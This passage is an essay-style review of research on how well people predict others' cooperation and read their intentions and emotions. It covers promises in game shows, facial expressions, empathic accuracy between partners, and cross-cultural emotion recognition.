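People predict each other's choices in a game better when they know about the game before they talk. Knowing gives defectors a reason to hide their plans, but it also lets people discuss what to do, ask for promises, and notice who avoids making them.

Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven (2012) showed people a Dutch game show that ends in a high-stakes prisoner's dilemma, and asked how likely each contestant was to cooperate. The viewers correctly expected more cooperation from women and from contestants who made a promise without being asked. On average, they rated cooperators 7 percentage points more likely to cooperate than defectors. That gap is about as small as in lie-detection experiments, where people believe truths 8 points more often than lies.

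The wording of a promise can also help reveal who will cooperate. Uyanga Turmunkh, Martijn van den Assem and Dennie van Dolder (2019) studied the British show *Golden Balls*, in which contestants choose to split a jackpot or steal it. They suspected that people who intend to steal would rather avoid an outright lie, and would choose words they could later defend as true. Such a contestant might say "I want us both to go home with something" instead of "I will split." Contestants who made conditional or merely implied promises were less likely to cooperate.

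A promise can also change what the speaker does. If most people dislike breaking their word, someone who promises to cooperate becomes more likely to do so. Her partner can predict this from the norm of keeping promises, without reading her intentions.

Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) offer a related explanation in *Altruists with Green Beards*, named after a thought experiment in evolutionary biology in which altruists have green beards and can therefore find one another. They argue that face-to-face promises make choices predictable because many players are conditional cooperators, not because cooperators carry a visible mark. Suppose that 90 per cent of people cooperate after a friendly conversation and 50 per cent after an awkward one. A player who remembers how well a conversation went will predict better than chance, even if she cannot tell which partners have a conscience.

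If this is right, part of the accuracy in these experiments comes from people influencing one another's intentions rather than reading ones that already existed. It would also help explain why small talk was not enough for Manson and colleagues' students, who had no chance to reach an understanding about the game. But the experiments also differed in how long people talked and in whether they made their own choices before guessing, and these differences could also have affected the results. A better experiment would announce the game to half the groups and forbid promises in half of those.

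### Whether expressions are hard to fake

Frank's theory also requires expressions that cheats find hard to copy. One candidate researchers have studied is the Duchenne smile, which raises the corners of the mouth and tightens the muscle around the eyes. Many psychologists took it as a sign of real enjoyment because they believed few people could tighten that muscle at will.

Eva Krumhuber and Antony Manstead (2009), however, found that people asked to pose a smile produced about as many Duchenne smiles as people shown something funny. In the experiment by Reed and colleagues, Duchenne and non-Duchenne smiles were both associated with cooperation, so the eye muscle didn't distinguish cooperators from defectors. The smilers' partners were not clearly more likely to cooperate in return. Reed and DeScioli suggest that the partners may have distrusted the smiles, or believed them and seen a chance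 to exploit the smiler.

Anger can make a threat more believable, as Reed, DeScioli and Pinker showed in 2014. In their online game, one player proposed how to split a dollar, and the other could accept the offer or reject it, leaving both with nothing. Before making an offer, the proposer watched a video of the other player and read her demand. When she demanded 70 per cent, proposers offered more if she looked angry. When she demanded only half, her expression made no difference, presumably because they already believed she would reject anything less.

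However, the player in the videos was an actress, and her anger persuaded people even though there was no real threat behind it. This supports Schelling's point that a visible temper can win concessions, but it also shows that a skilled performer can win them by faking anger.

Reed and DeScioli also used an actress in their experiments on fear. Participants played an explorer, and she played a scout who told them which way some warriors were coming from. They knew the scout had a 75 per cent chance of being a traitor who would lie. They believed her 25 per cent of the time when she looked neutral and 39 per cent of the time when she looked afraid. Since she could look afraid whether or not she was loyal, they should have ignored her expression and always assumed that she was lying. Given those odds, believing her more often would have lowered their expected accuracy from about 63 to 56 per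 cent.

These experiments measure whether observers respond to an expression, but they can't measure how often people fake it in real life. An actress may also be unusually good at faking expressions. If only one person in a hundred could fake anger convincingly, observers would usually be right to take it seriously.

Blushing is a better candidate for a sign that people can't fake, because hardly anyone can blush at will. In 2011, Corine Dijk and colleagues had people play a prisoner's dilemma against a virtual opponent who cheated them, then showed them a photograph of her either blushing or not. Those who saw the blushing photograph trusted her with more money afterwards and thought she was less likely to cheat again. But a blush that follows a betrayal can't warn the person who was cheated, and the absence of a blush beforehand doesn't show that someone is honest, because shameless people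 don't blush either.

In a 2018 article, the psychologists Carlos Crivelli and Alan Fridlund argue that people use facial displays to influence what others do, rather than to display inner feelings. A smile may invite someone to be friendly, and a scowl may warn them to back down, whatever the person making the face feels. An older study by Robert Kraut and Robert Johnston fits this view. Bowlers who had just made a good shot seldom smiled while facing the pins, but often did when they turned to their friends.

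This explains why a posed smile can predict cooperation as well as a felt one. A player who intends to cooperate wants her partner to know it, so she smiles deliberately, and the smile is still sincere. But if anyone can smile deliberately, Frank's reason for trusting emotional expressions no longer holds. Partners can then rely on a smile only where the smiler has little to gain by deceiving them or would suffer for it later.

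### Comparing the results with the thresholds

In Gauthier's model, with the cap game's payoffs, conditional cooperators do better than defectors only if p/q is greater than 1 + 1/r. Here p is the chance that two conditional cooperators recognise each other, q is the chance that a defector exploits one of them, and r is their share of the population. Since r can't exceed 1, conditional cooperators must be more than twice as likely to recognise each other as to be exploited by a defector.

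Suppose people recognise cooperators as often as they recognise truths (61 per cent) and defectors as often as they recognise lies (47 per cent). Then:

- p is 0.61 × 0.61, or about 0.37.
- q is the chance that the cooperator misreads the defector (0.53) times the chance that the defector reads her correctly (0.61), or about 0.32.

So p/q is about 1.15, well below 2. Because the 0.61 cancels out, p/q equals the share of cooperators people recognise divided by the share of defectors they mistake for cooperators.

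The experiments on cooperation provide more suitable numbers for the same calculation. The last column below shows how many times larger the receiver's gain from a favour must be than the giver's loss, if three quarters of the population are conditional cooperators.

| Evidence | Cooperators recognised | Defectors recognised | p/q | Benefit needed, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips, photographs and labels | 60% | 45% | 1.08 | 17 |
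| Lie detection, as a stand-in | 61% | 47% | 1.15 | 10 |
| Six announced games, if observers are trusting | 80% | 35% | 1.24 | 7 |
| Six announced games, if both errors are equally common | 60% | 60% | 1.48 | 4 |
| Frank, Gilovich and Regan | 89% | 40% | 1.49 | 4 |

None of these results gives a p/q of 2. The top of Sparks and colleagues' range, an odds ratio of 3.57, gives 1.89 if both errors are equally common. The calculation that assumes players err towards trust is probably closer to the truth, because Sparks and colleagues found that players expected more cooperation than they got. After small talk with no game announced, p/q is about 1, so no benefit would be large enough.

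If players in the cap game had predicted choices as accurately as those Frank and his colleagues studied, and had acted on their predictions, cooperators would have averaged 1.50 points and defectors 1.88, assuming 74 per cent of players were conditional cooperators. Fehr and Fischbacher also found in their own experiments that people predicted choices better than chance, but that selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators.

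Earnings are a fair test by Frank's own standard. Frank (2005), in a reply also called *Altruists with Green Beards*, says that economists should add a taste such as conscience to their models only if it plausibly doesn't stop people from competing successfully for resources. With this level of accuracy, conscience fails that test at a ratio of two to one. It could pass at four to one or more, and many ordinary favours, such as lending a neighbour a ladder, are that efficient.

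The calculation treats each laboratory choice as evidence of a player's lasting type. Some of the students who defected may have been conditional cooperators who distrusted a particular partner, so the experiments may understate or overstate how well people recognise character. The model also assumes that errors are independent, but two people who have just had a friendly conversation are likely to misjudge each other in the same direction. Most of the players were also students with a few dollars at stake.

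Players also could not refuse to play with someone they distrusted. Choosing partners would help cooperators, because they could avoid suspected defectors instead of defecting against them. But at the accuracy Frank and his colleagues measured, 19 per cent of the partners cooperators approved would still have defected.

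## Whether friends and partners read each other better

When people lend large sums or start a business, they usually choose friends, relatives or colleagues they have known for years over someone they have just met. If closeness made people much easier to read, those who know each other could sustain cooperation by seeing each other's intentions, even though strangers read one another poorly.

### Guessing what someone was thinking

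The psychologist William Ickes developed a way to measure empathic accuracy. He described it in an interview with Bye (2011):

1. Researchers film two people talking without telling them beforehand.
2. Each person watches the tape alone, stops it wherever she had a distinct thought or feeling, and writes it down.
3. Each then watches the tape again. The researchers pause it wherever the other person reported a thought or feeling, and she guesses what it was.
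4. Raters give each guess points for how closely it matches the report, and convert the total into a score from 0 to 100.

Hall and Schmid Mast (2007), in *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, used a version of the paradigm in which 197 students watched 16 clips of people they didn't know. At the end of one clip, the person on screen had felt "BORED!" A viewer who guessed that the person was interested got 0 points, one who guessed calm listening without emotion got 1, and one who guessed boredom and discomfort got the maximum of 2. Someone whose guesses were split equally among these three kinds would score 50 per cent.

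The viewers averaged 6.87 points out of 32, or 21 per cent. To find out how much viewers could score by luck, Hall and Schmid Mast shuffled some viewers' answers among the clips and marked them again. The shuffled answers scored 6 per cent.

Ickes gave similar figures. People score about 5 per cent if they know only the general theme of a conversation and rely on stereotypes. Strangers who have just talked score about 20 per cent, close friends about 30 per cent, and married couples the same or slightly more. Hardly anyone scores above 60. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy* puts typical scores at 25 to 35 per cent.

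Guessing scores about 5 per cent on this test and 50 per cent in lie-detection studies, so these scores aren't comparable with the 54 per cent average for spotting lies. Strangers clearly learn something from a conversation and friends learn more, but even close friends miss more than two thirds of the available points.

### What friends know that strangers don't

In 1992, Linda Stinson and Ickes compared pairs of male friends with pairs of male strangers. The friends guessed each other's thoughts more accurately. They also talked more and had more similar personalities, but neither difference explained their accuracy. Their advantage came mainly from knowing about each other's lives, which helped them guess thoughts about events in another place or time. If a man goes quiet when someone mentions Friday, a friend may know that he has a hospital appointment that day.

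Thomas and Fletcher (2003), in *Mind-Reading Accuracy in Intimate Relationships*, compared 50 dating couples with their friends and with strangers, and also found that accuracy rose with acquaintance. But it doesn't seem to keep rising. In *On-line empathic accuracy in marital interaction* (1997), Thomas, Fletcher and Lange filmed 74 married couples discussing their problems and found that those who had married more recently read each other better. The study compared different couples instead of following the same ones, so it can't show that people get worse at reading their spouses, but it doesn't support the idea that they keep getting better either.

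Words convey much of what observers learn. In Hall and Schmid Mast's experiment, participants who saw and heard the clips scored 28 per cent, as did those who only heard them, so seeing the person added almost nothing to hearing them. Those who read a transcript scored 19 per cent, and those who watched without sound scored 13 per cent. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, but participants who had the words in any form did clearly better than those who had only the picture. Tone of voice also helped, since participants who heard the words did better than those who read them.

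The method may exaggerate the importance of words. People reported their thoughts while listening to themselves on tape, so what they had said could have influenced what they remembered thinking. Hall and Schmid Mast think this probably had little effect, because they told people to report only what they distinctly remembered, but they can't rule it out.

### Confidence grows faster than accuracy

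Couples may know each other less well than they think. Swann and Gill (1997), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, asked people in 57 dating couples to predict their partners' answers to questionnaires, such as how much the partner enjoyed going to a bar or playing board games. They also studied college roommates. Eyal, Steffel and Epley, in *Perspective Mistaking*, had people predict either their partner's opinions or a stranger's. The table shows how many answers people predicted exactly and how many they thought they had.

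| Who made the predictions | Questions | Expected from blind guessing | Right | Believed right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating partners, on activities | 37 | 5.3 | 10.8 | 21.8 |
| Dating partners, on self-esteem | 20 | 4.0 | 8.7 | 13.1 |
| Roommates after six weeks, on activities | 9 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| Romantic partners, on opinions | 21 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 13.4 |
| Strangers, on the same opinions | 21 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 8.3 |

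In the last two rows, people got only 1.2 more answers right for a partner than for a stranger, but believed they had got 5.1 more right.

Requiring an exact match is a strict test. If a man rates bowling 5 out of 7 and his girlfriend guesses 6, she gets no credit, even though she knows he likes it. On the activities questionnaire, people's predictions correlated at 0.57 with their partner's answers. When Swann and Gill paired the same predictions with the answers of a random person of the partner's sex, the correlation was 0.28. So partners do know a good deal about each other beyond what they could guess from general knowledge of men and women.

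But their confidence is a poor guide to how much they know. On three of the four questionnaires, Swann and Gill found almost no relationship between how confident people were and how well their predictions matched their partner's pattern of answers. People who were more involved in their relationship were more confident but generally no more accurate. Over six weeks, roommates' average confidence rose from 63 to 70 per cent, while their accuracy improved too little to distinguish from chance.

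Swann and Gill suggest that having a rich picture of someone makes people confident in their judgments about that person, whether or not the details are relevant. A woman who learns that her boyfriend gives to charity and goes to church may feel surer that he has had few sexual partners, although neither fact is much evidence of that. A business partner could make the same mistake about someone's honesty with money.

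Closeness can also make people careless. Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010), in *The closeness-communication bias*, had people follow directions from a friend or a stranger who couldn't see all the objects they could. People following a friend's directions were more likely to reach for an object that only they could see, which the friend couldn't have meant. In another experiment, 24 married couples tried to convey particular meanings with ambiguous phrases. According to *Familiarity breeds overconfidence* (2021), spouses and strangers understood the speakers equally well, but speakers overestimated their success more with their spouses. Savitsky and colleagues think people keep checking what a stranger knows because they realise they have to, and stop checking with a friend.

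### Feeling transparent

People also overestimate how well others can read them. Thomas Gilovich, Kenneth Savitsky and Victoria Medvec called this the illusion of transparency in 1998. In one experiment, people took turns lying to a small group. The liars thought about half of the other players would identify them, but only about a quarter did. In another, people tried to hide their disgust at a foul drink. They expected about half of the observers to work out which drink was the foul one, but only a little over a third did.

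Gilovich and colleagues think this happens because people start from their own experience, which is vivid to them, and don't allow enough for the fact that others can't feel it. A man whose heart is pounding knows nobody can hear it but still finds it hard to believe he looks calm.

Thinking about the other person doesn't necessarily help. Eyal and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which people who imagined a close partner's point of view overestimated by even more how well the partner could read their values and feelings.

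The illusion may help people cooperate, as Capraro and Halpern's model implies, but it can also cause trouble between honest people. A woman who thinks her business partner can see that she is unhappy may never tell him, and then resent him for ignoring it.

### Thoughts that partners would rather not know

Sometimes people may read a partner badly because the truth would hurt. In 1995, Jeffry Simpson, William Ickes and Tami Blackstone filmed dating couples while they rated pictures of other people as possible dates, then tested how well each partner could guess the other's thoughts. People were least accurate when they felt close to their partner but insecure about the relationship, and their partner was rating very attractive people. Blanke and Riediger (2019), in *Reading thoughts and feelings in other people*, cite the study as evidence that inaccuracy can accompany greater satisfaction.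 The result fits the idea that people avoid painful knowledge, but worry may also have distracted these people from what their partner was saying.

Motivation can improve accuracy too. Ickes told Bye that men did as well as women once researchers paid them for accurate guesses. He also said that maritally abusive men tended to assume women constantly have critical and rejecting thoughts about men. When these men watched a distressed woman talk about her marriage, they reported contempt and guessed her thoughts less accurately than other men did. Years of marriage won't correct a man's beliefs about his wife if he reads everything she does as evidence for them.

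In 1986, Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks described how closeness could make lies harder to spot. As dating couples became more involved, they grew more confident that they could tell when their partner was lying. More confident people presumed more honesty from their partners, and those who presumed more honesty caught fewer lies.

Friends seem to get better at reading each other's feelings. *A longitudinal study of the development of emotional deception detection* followed 45 pairs of new friends and found that they read a friend's true emotions better than a stranger's. They improved over time mostly because their friends' expressions changed, not because they became more skilful observers. New friends may simply stop hiding things from each other, in which case they would have no similar advantage in reading a friend who was determined to deceive them.

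Reading a partner well may not be very important to a relationship, since accurate couples are only slightly happier than inaccurate ones. Haran Sened and colleagues combined 21 studies in 2017 and found a correlation of about 0.13 between empathic accuracy and satisfaction. With a correlation that weak, the person who reads their partner better would be the more satisfied of two people about 54 per cent of the time. Satisfaction could also improve accuracy, since happy partners may tell each other more. Hittner and Haase (2021) describe the findings as mixed and propose that the benefits of accuracy depend on a couple's socioeconomic status.

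### Asking works better than imagining

In 25 experiments by Eyal and colleagues, telling people to imagine another person's perspective didn't reliably improve their accuracy in reading others, and overall it made them slightly worse. Participants had to recognise emotions from faces and postures, tell real smiles from fake ones, spot lies, and predict what a partner would like. Putting yourself in someone's shoes is common advice, and when the researchers described tests of social understanding to 336 people, 68 per cent expected that doing so would make people more accurate.

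In the last experiment, one member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would respond to 20 statements, such as whether they would like to spend a year in London or Paris. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements.

- Those who used whatever strategy they liked got 4.9 exactly right.
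- Those who imagined their partner's day got 4.0 right.
- Those who asked got 8.6 right.

Some people asked about only half of the statements, and they improved only on those. Asking also made little difference to people's confidence, which they rated at 7.6 out of 10 if they had asked and 7.3 if they had used their own strategy.

Imagining a partner's perspective may fail because it replaces one imperfect guide, a person's own opinions, with another. Couples often agree, so a husband who assumes that his wife shares his opinions will often be right. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which spouses would have been more accurate if they had assumed that their partner shared all their views.

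These questions gave partners no reason to lie. Asking reveals much less when someone has a reason to lie. A man borrowing £200 for his boiler, for example, will say he means to repay it whether or not he does. But when people want to be understood, asking them directly helps more than a good deal of insight.

### Judging character

A lender cares more about whether a borrower generally pays people back than about what he is thinking. Friends have a clearer advantage in judging this, because they have seen how he behaves on many occasions.

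In 2010, Brian Connelly and Deniz Ones combined 263 samples, covering more than 44,000 people whose personalities others had rated. Raters who saw the person often were a little more accurate, but only those who were close to the person were much more accurate. Other people's ratings also predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did.

This seems to conflict with Swann and Gill's finding that accuracy barely grows as relationships go on. But all their couples had been dating for at least three weeks, and they cite earlier research suggesting that people learn most about each other early on. Someone can know a friend far better than a stranger does and still learn little more about her as the years pass.

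Connelly and Ones found that closeness greatly improved the accuracy of ratings for traits that are hard to see, such as emotional stability, but hardly improved it for traits that people strongly approve or disapprove of, such as agreeableness. This exception matters for cooperation because agreeableness includes kindness and willingness to cooperate. People have good reason to look agreeable in front of their friends, and friends may be reluctant to think badly of them. A friend may therefore be better at judging whether someone will finish a job than whether they will share the profits fairly.

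### What people don't know about themselves

Even a perfect reader could learn only what is in someone's mind, and people are sometimes wrong about themselves. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their behaviour, and explain it with the same theories they would apply to anyone else's.

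Critics thought this went too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that many of the experiments gave different groups different versions, so a participant who saw only one couldn't know how she would have reacted to the other. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report accurately on what they are attending to at the time, even if they explain its causes badly. Eyal and colleagues accept that people misjudge their own mental processes, but say that reports of conscious beliefs, emotions and attitudes are still the best predictors of behaviour. These arguments give some support to Ickes's method, because it asks people what they thought and not why.

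Promises depend on a different kind of self-knowledge, which is knowing what one will do later. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000) asked students whether they would buy a daffodil at a charity sale several weeks away. About 83 per cent said they would, but only 43 per cent did. Someone who read every student's intention perfectly and expected them all to act on it would have been right about at most 60 students in 100, the 43 who bought a flower and the 17 who had never planned to. Someone who expected nobody to buy one would have been right about 57.

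The students predicted that 56 per cent of their fellow students would buy a daffodil, which was much closer to the truth than their predictions about themselves. Epley and Dunning suggest that people judge others by how people generally behave, but judge themselves by their own good intentions.

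## Whether reading people depends on a shared culture

Friends read each other better than strangers do mainly because they know about each other's lives. Two strangers from the same country also share some knowledge, such as a language and a sense of when it is polite to smile. If people need that shared background to read one another, a trader who judges customers well at home will misread customers abroad. Most research on this question has tested how well people recognize emotions. An observer learns less from someone's emotions than from their intentions, but emotions are easier to study in many countries at once.

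### The same faces in New Guinea

By the late 1960s, psychologists had found that people in many countries chose the same emotion words for the same photographs of faces. But they might all have learned what the expressions meant from the same films. Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen therefore tested the Fore, a people in the New Guinea highlands who, Ekman (1993) argues, could not have learned the meanings from the media. An experimenter told each person a short story, such as one about someone alone in a house with a wild pig in the doorway, and asked which of three photographs matched it.

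For the stories about happiness and anger, adults picked the expected face at least 82 per cent of the time, when guessing would have scored 33 per cent. They did worse on fear, picking the fearful face 64 per cent of the time when the other two were angry and disgusted, but only 28 per cent of the time when the others were surprised and sad. Penn State's *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, which reproduces the results, says that children seemed to do better than adults, but the children chose between only two photographs, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent.

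Ekman also filmed nine Fore people showing how they would look in such situations, and asked 34 American students which of six emotions each expression showed. The students identified happiness 73 per cent of the time and sadness 68 per cent, but surprise only 27 per cent and fear 18 per cent. Guessing would have been right 17 per cent of the time. A 2026 review, *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, describes the Americans' accuracy as high, which is fair for happiness and sadness but not for fear.

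Fifty years later, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) examined facial expressions outside experiments. According to Technology Networks' *The 16 Facial Expressions Most Commonly Shared Around the World*, the researchers used software to analyse about 6 million YouTube clips from 144 countries. Each kind of expression tended to occur in particular contexts, and about 70 per cent of this pattern held across 12 world regions.

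That is good evidence that people in the modern world use their faces in similar ways, but it doesn't mean that an observer abroad would read 70 per cent of faces correctly. The software linked expressions to occasions such as weddings rather than to feelings, and a wedding guest may smile because someone is filming him. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a 2024 experiment, partly addresses this by asking participants what they felt as they watched 2,185 emotional videos. Many facial movements differed in strength between Japan and the West but went with similar feelings. However, YouTube users and online volunteers have all seen plenty of films, so neither study can replace the ones in remote places.

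### How the question changes the answer

Ekman and Friesen had earlier asked other Fore people to choose from six emotion words instead of matching faces to stories. The table shows how often people gave the expected answer. The ranges in the last column cover different sets of photographs.

| Expression | Americans choosing a word | Fore choosing a Pidgin word | Fore adults matching a face to a story |
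|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 97% | 99% | 86–100% |
| Anger | 69% | 56% | 82–87% |
| Sadness | 73% | 55% | 69–87% |
| Disgust | 82% | 29% | 77–89% |
| Surprise | 91% | 38% | 65–71% |
| Fear | 88% | 46% | 28–87% |

Having fewer options explains only part of the improvement. After a correction for guessing, the score for disgust still rises from about 15 per cent with words to at least 66 per cent with stories. In *Universality Reconsidered*, Gendron (2018) notes that the Fore who chose words were the more Westernised group, so contact with outsiders can't explain why the group given stories did better.

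The stories probably helped by giving people extra information. The happy story included the word "happy", and only one of the three faces looked pleasant, so someone who could only tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones would have picked the right face every time. That can't explain all the results, since the Fore picked the fearful face over two other unpleasant ones about twice as often as they would have by guessing. Still, high scores on this test overstate how finely people read emotions.

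*Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal* (Gendron, Roberson and colleagues, 2014) tested villagers from the Himba, a herding people in Namibia, and visitors to a Boston museum without using stories. Participants sorted 36 photographs of people posing one of five emotions or a neutral face into piles, so that everyone in a pile felt the same emotion. Himba participants put the smiling faces together and the wide-eyed faces together, but mixed up scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses. The Americans came closer to the expected piles, though they also mixed pouts with wrinkled noses unless the experimenter had first listed the emotions. By one measure of how well the piles matched the expected emotions, the Himba scored 50 per cent and the Americans 67 per cent.

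The groups also described their piles differently. Americans used an average of 4.5 emotion words each, while the Himba used fewer than one and more often named an action, such as laughing or looking at something. Some early research may have hidden this difference. In the 1960s, when Fore participants gave answers such as "she is just looking", the researchers asked them for a feeling word instead.

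Free labelling, in which people describe a face in their own words, gives the universalist view the least support. Ekman says Carroll Izard found agreement on most emotions even with this method, but Izard's participants came from literate societies. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of Tanzania. Hadza participants called scowling faces angry 65 per cent of the time, but they often called frowning, gasping and nose-wrinkling faces angry too.

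### A frightened face that looks like a threat

People in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea tend to see a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners usually read as fear. In *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*, Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016) showed four faces to 58 Trobriand teenagers and 58 Spanish ones and asked which person was about to attack someone. Of the Trobrianders, 78 per cent chose the gasping face. The Spaniards' most common choice was the scowl, at 47 per cent.

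In an earlier experiment by Crivelli and colleagues, all 36 Trobrianders asked to find a happy face chose the smile, but only 6 per cent chose the scowl as the angry face. The photographs showed posed Western faces, and people might read their neighbours' faces more accurately. Even so, islanders might think a frightened foreigner was about to hit someone.

Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded in a 2019 review that, both within and between cultures, people don't make the standard expression for each emotion reliably enough for an observer to infer the emotion from the face alone. In one study they discuss, researchers held one-year-olds' arms still to make them angry. The babies made the expected angry face only 24 per cent of the time, and more than half made the face supposed to show surprise.

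The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Gendron accepts that people in small-scale societies rarely confuse pleasant expressions with unpleasant ones. A trader abroad can therefore usually tell that a customer is unhappy with him. He is less likely to know whether she is angry, afraid or disgusted, which makes it harder to guess what she will do next.

### People read their own group a little better

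In 2002, Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady combined studies of more than 22,000 people judging emotions across cultures. Average accuracy, corrected for guessing, was 58 per cent, and people scored about 9 percentage points higher when judging members of their own national, ethnic or regional group. The gap was smaller between groups that had more contact with each other. With the same correction, average accuracy at spotting lies falls from 54 per cent to 8 per cent, so people seem far better at naming emotions, even those of foreigners, than at detecting lies.

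However, this comparison overstates how well people read emotions, because nearly all the studies used posed expressions and let people choose from a list of emotions. A model who wrinkles her nose for a photographer isn't disgusted, so the scores measure how much people agree about what a pose means, not how often they know what someone feels.

Voices show a similar pattern. In 2021, Petri Laukka and Elfenbein combined 37 studies and found that people recognised many emotions in foreign voices better than chance, but did better with voices from their own culture. The gap was wider when the cultures' values differed more.

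Researchers have three main explanations for why people read members of their own group better. Ekman's explanation starts with display rules, which Paul Ekman Group's *Universal Facial Expressions* defines as learned rules about when, how and to whom people should show emotion. In an experiment from the early 1970s, Japanese and American students made similar faces when they watched unpleasant films alone, but the Japanese students smiled more when a researcher was with them. Display rules explain why a foreigner's real feelings may be hard to see, but they are less useful for explaining the results with posed photographs, because the models were trying to show an emotion clearly.

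Elfenbein's explanation is that expressions have dialects, as languages do. In 2007, she and her colleagues asked people in Quebec and Gabon to pose emotions, and the two groups used somewhat different muscles for several of them. People judged their own group's poses more accurately, especially for the emotions that differed most. When the researchers used standardised poses without these differences, the advantage disappeared. *Vocal communication across cultures* points out that such dialects must have limits, since no culture is likely to use frowns as smiles. It adds that researchers know much less about how people in different cultures produce emotional sounds than about how they hear them.

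The third explanation is motivation. In 2010, Steven Young and Kurt Hugenberg told people that some of the faces they were about to judge belonged to people who shared their personality type. The types were invented, but people read emotions more accurately in those they believed shared their type. Dialects can't explain this result, since the faces were otherwise alike. But motivation alone can't easily explain the results from Quebec and Gabon, because people could still see which group a face came from when the poses were standardised, so dialects and motivation probably both contribute.

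### More open expression where people had less in common

People may also learn to show their feelings more openly when others would otherwise struggle to read them. In countries whose people descend from settlers of many origins, those settlers often lacked a common language or customs, so they had good reason to make their feelings obvious. People in a village where everyone knows the customs have less need to do so.

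Magdalena Rychlowska and colleagues tested this idea in 2015. They counted how many countries the ancestors of each present-day population had come from over the past 500 years. Across 32 countries, people in countries with more diverse ancestry believed more strongly that people should express emotions openly. In a second study, of nine countries, people's ideas of what smiles are for also varied with the diversity of their country's ancestry.

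In 2016, Wood, Rychlowska and Niedenthal reanalysed data from 92 papers and found that people were better at recognising expressions from another country if its population had more diverse ancestry. This suggests that how easily people can be read depends partly on how much they have needed to make themselves understood.

The evidence is still only a correlation between countries. Many of the countries with the most diverse ancestry are in the Americas, and they share more than migration, including a history of European settlement. Open expression also doesn't necessarily help people detect cheats, since a dishonest shopkeeper can smile openly too.

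### Spotting lies by foreigners

In a 1990 study, Charles Bond and his colleagues filmed Americans and Jordanians telling lies and truths. People from both countries could detect their compatriots' lies slightly better than chance, but not foreigners' lies. In 2000, Bond and Adnan Atoum repeated the comparison with Americans, Jordanians and Indians, and this time people could detect foreigners' lies, even when they didn't understand the language. In some conditions, they were also more inclined to think that foreigners were lying.

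These results are less contradictory than they seem, because a small difference can easily appear in one experiment and not in the next. People seldom score much above 54 per cent with compatriots, so their scores can drop only a few points with foreigners. The tendency to suspect foreigners may matter more in practice, because it can make honest people lose business without helping anyone catch liars.

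People around the world share the mistaken belief that liars avoid eye contact. In 2006, a team that Bond organised asked 2,320 people in 58 countries how they could tell when someone was lying, and nearly two thirds mentioned it. The belief may do particular harm when people from different cultures meet, since in some places people look down to show respect.

### Societies that say minds are unknowable

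In many Pacific societies, people say that nobody can know what someone else is thinking. In 2008, the anthropologists Joel Robbins and Alan Rumsey collected several accounts of this belief, which they called "the opacity of other minds". The Urapmin of Papua New Guinea, whom Robbins had studied, doubt that people's words reveal what is in their hearts, and put more trust in what people do and give.

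The doctrine may be closer to good manners than to a theory of psychology. Someone who announces what his neighbour is thinking may seem to claim an authority over her that he doesn't have. People who hold the doctrine could still guess at others' thoughts privately, so it doesn't necessarily mean that they can't read each other or have given up trying. Himba participants who said that a face was "looking" may likewise have had ideas about the person's feelings that they didn't think to mention.

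An experiment on the Fijian island of Yasawa supports this view. Rita McNamara and colleagues reported in 2019 that Yasawans, who normally avoid speculating about other people's thoughts, judged accidental harm more harshly than failed attempts to do harm, while North Americans did not. But after the researchers prompted Yasawans to think about thoughts instead of actions, they judged the failed attempts more harshly. Yasawans could evidently take intentions into account, but usually gave them less weight.

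In a 2016 study, Clark Barrett and colleagues asked 322 people in Los Angeles, a Ukrainian village and eight small-scale societies to judge stories about harmful acts. In some stories, a man took someone else's bag, either to steal it or because he thought it was his own. People in every society gave intentions some weight, but how much varied greatly. Intentions mattered most to people in the two Western communities and least to people on the Fijian island of Yasawa.

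A community that judges people by results has less need to read their intentions in order to cooperate. If a borrower who fails to repay £200 loses his good name, whatever his excuse, his lender doesn't have to work out whether he ever meant to pay. The drawback is that an honest borrower who can't repay because his boat sank loses his good name just as a cheat would.

### Different minds within one culture

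Autistic and non-autistic people from the same town share a language and most customs, so comparing them can help show whether people also need similar minds to understand each other. The autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued in 2012 that they do. He calls the mutual misunderstanding that McGeer describes between autistic and non-autistic people the double empathy problem, and he attributes it to differences in their experiences.

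If he is right, non-autistic people should have trouble reading autistic people, and autistic people should read each other relatively well. In 2016, Rosanna Edey and colleagues found only the first of these effects. They asked people to move triangles on a screen to portray actions such as coaxing or mocking. Non-autistic viewers understood animations by non-autistic people better than those by autistic people, but autistic viewers had no advantage with animations by autistic people.

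Catherine Crompton and colleagues got a more favourable result in 2020. They told a story to one person, who repeated it to a second, and so on along a chain of eight. Chains of autistic people preserved about as many details as chains of non-autistic people, while chains that alternated autistic and non-autistic people lost more. The experiment had 72 participants but only three chains of each kind. One forgetful person near the start of a chain leaves everyone after them with less to pass on, so a couple of people could have produced much of the difference.

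Crompton and colleagues published a larger study of 311 people in 2025 and found no significant difference between the three kinds of chain. The earlier result may have been due to chance, and it is no longer good evidence that similar minds communicate better. But people can repeat a story accurately without knowing why someone told it to them, so the new study doesn't settle whether autistic and non-autistic people misjudge each other's intentions.

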